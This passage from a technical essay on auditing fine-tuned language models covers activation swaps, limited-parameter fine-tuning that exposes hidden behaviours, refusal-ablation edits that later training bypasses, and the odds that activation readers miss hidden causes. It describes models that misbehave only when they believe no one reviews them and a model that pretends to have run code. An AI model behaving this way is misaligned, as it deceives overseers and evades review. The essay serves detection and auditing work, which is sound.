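The outcome of a swap depends on the layer L. A swap at the very end of the network is guaranteed to succeed because the activations there already contain the answer. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with "true"/"false" and "cat"/"dog" prompts, copying from layers before the successful ones rarely changed the answer. When copying from later layers, the model increasingly just wrote the source run's word, "true". A swap that works only at such late layers shows that the activations carry the output, which an auditor could have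 read without a swap. It is better to try a range of layers and find the earliest one that works.

The results also depend on the choice of tokens. Sharma and Trivedi replaced activations at every position, including each new token as the model wrote it. When they replaced only the prompt's activations, the repair still worked up to about two thirds of the way through the misaligned Qwen model, but in deeper layers most of the misalignment came back. Laubrock found that, from mid-depth onwards, activations at the question after a text transferred a change in judgement between checkpoints, while activations at the text itself did not.

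Researchers also measure success in different ways. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer at a time and compares the probabilities of a good and a bad prewritten answer, while Sharma and Trivedi let the model write its own answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. The medical study in the previous section gives a reason to prefer testing what the model writes, because a direction that removed the model's preference between prewritten answers had much less effect on its own writing.

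### What a successful swap carries

If the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 15 produce the behaviour in the base model, then those activations contain the cause. But the cause need not be the kind of concept the auditor has in mind.

It could be the finished answer. Sharma and Trivedi restored knowledge of hazardous biology to an unlearned model by giving it the original model's activations. To find out what these contained, they shuffled the multiple-choice options in the original model's copy of the question. The unlearned model then picked the letter that was right for the shuffled version 61% of the time, and the letter that was right for its own version only 13% of the time. The swap had delivered a letter, so it was no evidence that the unlearned model still had the knowledge. (Other tests suggested that it kept some.)

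The transferred difference could also be a change in where the model looks for information. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped only attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. Swapping the patterns in the middle layers transferred between 61% and 73% of a difference that post-training had made. These patterns route information that the model gets from elsewhere and contain no description of the behaviour. The paper accordingly describes post-training as tuning a mechanism that the model had already learned.

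The cause could also be something that nobody has named. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose accuracy had risen well above the base model's 36.3%. The researchers' candidate cause was a set of coordinates they call the Fourier plane, but copying these into the base model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions along which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. If the researchers had copied only whole activations, they might well have credited the Fourier plane.

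Swapping activations shows where information starts to affect the output, but not which weights produced that information, and its source may lie further upstream. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this point by comparing swaps of activations with swaps of weights.

Philosophers have long studied the difference between carrying information and representing something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although the tree has no use for it.

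Researchers can test this with Harding's criteria, using probes to check whether an activation carries the information and interventions to check whether the model uses it. The third criterion, misrepresentation, requires that the activation could be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a small circuit that has to determine whether two faces show the same expression. When an internal variable has the value for "same" although the expressions differ, it is natural to say that the circuit misrepresents them, which helps explain its wrong answer.

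An auditor can look for mistakes that make sense as the result of a false belief about the grader. If a user falsely tells the concept model that the grader hates chocolate, g falls to 0 and the model leaves chocolate out of the recipe. The reweighted model can't make that mistake, because nothing in it represents the grader's tastes.

Yetman argues that a diagnostic test doesn't need the third criterion, because if representation explains only success and misrepresentation explains only failure, then neither explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes, because checking use already involves switching a model's internal truth-values and observing the effect. The disagreement matters little to auditors in practice, since they would run much the same experiment either way.

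Yetman's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that Harding's criteria apply relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a property for one task and not for another. Yetman considers this a loss of generality. For an audit, it seems about right to judge representation task by task, since a Taboo model might use "moon" to write hints and ignore it while doing arithmetic. An auditor who tested the model only on arithmetic would then learn nothing about the hints.

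### Learning speed with few trainable parameters

Further training offers another kind of evidence. A model that already has a hidden behaviour may need only a small push to show it openly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests this by training a suspect on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters. After 100 steps, a language model scores how strongly the suspect shows the behaviour on new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are simply easier to learn, the researchers usually divide by the score from training all the parameters:

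R = score with fraction p / score with all parameters.

The experiments used five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours. For most behaviours, the gap between the misbehaving models and the controls was largest when between 3% and 10% of the parameters were trained. Training all the parameters tended to close the gap because the controls then learned the behaviour too.

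The useful range varies with the model and the behaviour, but was roughly 3% to 25% across the experiments. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, training 5% of the adapter gave an R of 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which other researchers had already found in this model. R was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs.

Such results suggest that the model needed little change to show a behaviour, but they don't show why, because both explanations predict fast learning. If the model has a functional edit with a narrow trigger, training only has to widen the trigger, and if it has a concept that is usually inactive, training only has to activate it.

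The auditor might be able to separate the two explanations by varying the test, teaching the suspect model one consequence of the supposed concept and measuring another. The experiments on seven AuditBench models came close to this, because the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For instance, the model that is sceptical of AI regulation was trained on answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment, and it learned this more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. But the original model had not been through any of AuditBench's training, so a fairer control would be another AuditBench model with an unrelated behaviour.

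The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't recover the trigger. Its developers haven't measured its rates of false alarms and misses.

### An intact edit without its behaviour

Later training can also separate a weight edit from its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, began by building steering into the weights of five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They found a direction d that mediates refusal and removed it from the matrices that write to the residual stream:

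W′ = W − ddᵀW.

This has the same form as Astra's repair of the looping model, with α = 1 and every column treated. Two of the models got a weaker, layer-by-layer version. The models' average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, so the edit had lost 69% of its effect. One model, SOLAR, refused slightly more often than it had before the edit. The same fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so it had specifically counteracted the edit.

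An obvious guess is that training put the missing weights back. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the matrices' strength along d had returned:

ρ = (‖dᵀW(after training)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖dᵀW(original)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖).

A value of 1 would mean full recovery. The average was 0.004 across all the experiments, which included a second behaviour and a second kind of training, and about 0.01 for the models that had started refusing again. In those models, the edit was still almost entirely there even though the behaviour had largely reverted.

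Glass and colleagues conclude that the models learned a new route to refusal that bypasses the edit, but they didn't trace that route. Training may instead have rebuilt a little of the old one. The ratio ρ measures the total size of the weights along d, and a new component with 1% of the original size could still have a noticeable effect if it lined up closely with the activations that harmful requests produce. Removing d again from the retrained models would help to settle this. If they still refused, refusal would no longer depend on d.

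A recognisable edit in ΔW may no longer control the model's behaviour, as with the edited facts that later training disabled. The result also depends on the later training. After reinforcement learning with a reward model, which gave a much sparser signal in favour of refusing, the refusal rate was still only 7%.

### How much a silent reading is worth

Several of these tests start with an activation reader, which often detects nothing. How strongly that result supports a functional edit depends on how often the reader would miss each kind of cause.

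Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a model has an odd behaviour and considers the two explanations equally likely. Purely for illustration, say that the reader misses 30% of represented concepts and finds nothing in 90% of functional edits. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a silent reading:

odds for a functional edit = (1/1) × (0.9/0.3) = 3 to 1.

That is a probability of 75%, so an auditor who concluded that there was an edit would be wrong in one case out of four, even with a reader that catches most concepts. If the auditor had started at 4 to 1 in favour of a concept, a concept would remain slightly more likely than an edit after the reader found nothing.

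Many readers are worse than that. Activation oracles named the secret word of a Taboo model in only 21% of attempts on the harder test, a miss rate of 79%. With that figure the odds become 0.9/0.79, or about 1.1 to 1, so a reader finding nothing is almost no evidence. Readers miss things partly because a direction can affect a model without being readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that steer a model towards a task even though the logit lens can't decode them.

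A positive reading is stronger evidence under the same assumptions. The reader responds to 70% of concepts and 10% of functional edits, so a positive reading gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a concept.

A second reader helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two readers with independent errors both detect nothing, each result triples the odds, moving them from even to 9 to 1. If both read the same wrong layer, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

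The auditor can replace the invented miss rate with one measured on planted controls. The auditor trains n models that each contain a known concept, confirms by intervention that the behaviour depends on it, and has the reader run on all of them by an operator who isn't told what to look for. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

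| Planted concepts, all found | 3/n | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | Odds for a functional edit after silence, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 30 to 1 |

The last column assumes even odds at the start and a reader that finds nothing in 90% of functional edits. The 90% figure also needs measuring, with planted edits like those ROME makes. A single miss among the 30 concepts raises the upper bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

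The bound applies only to concepts like the planted ones. Thirty models that learned strong, simple concepts from synthetic documents provide little evidence about a weak concept that a suspect model learned from demonstrations. Szablewski and colleagues' inconsistent rankings of training methods make this a serious concern. The controls should therefore share the suspect model's base model and, as far as the auditor knows it, its kind of training.
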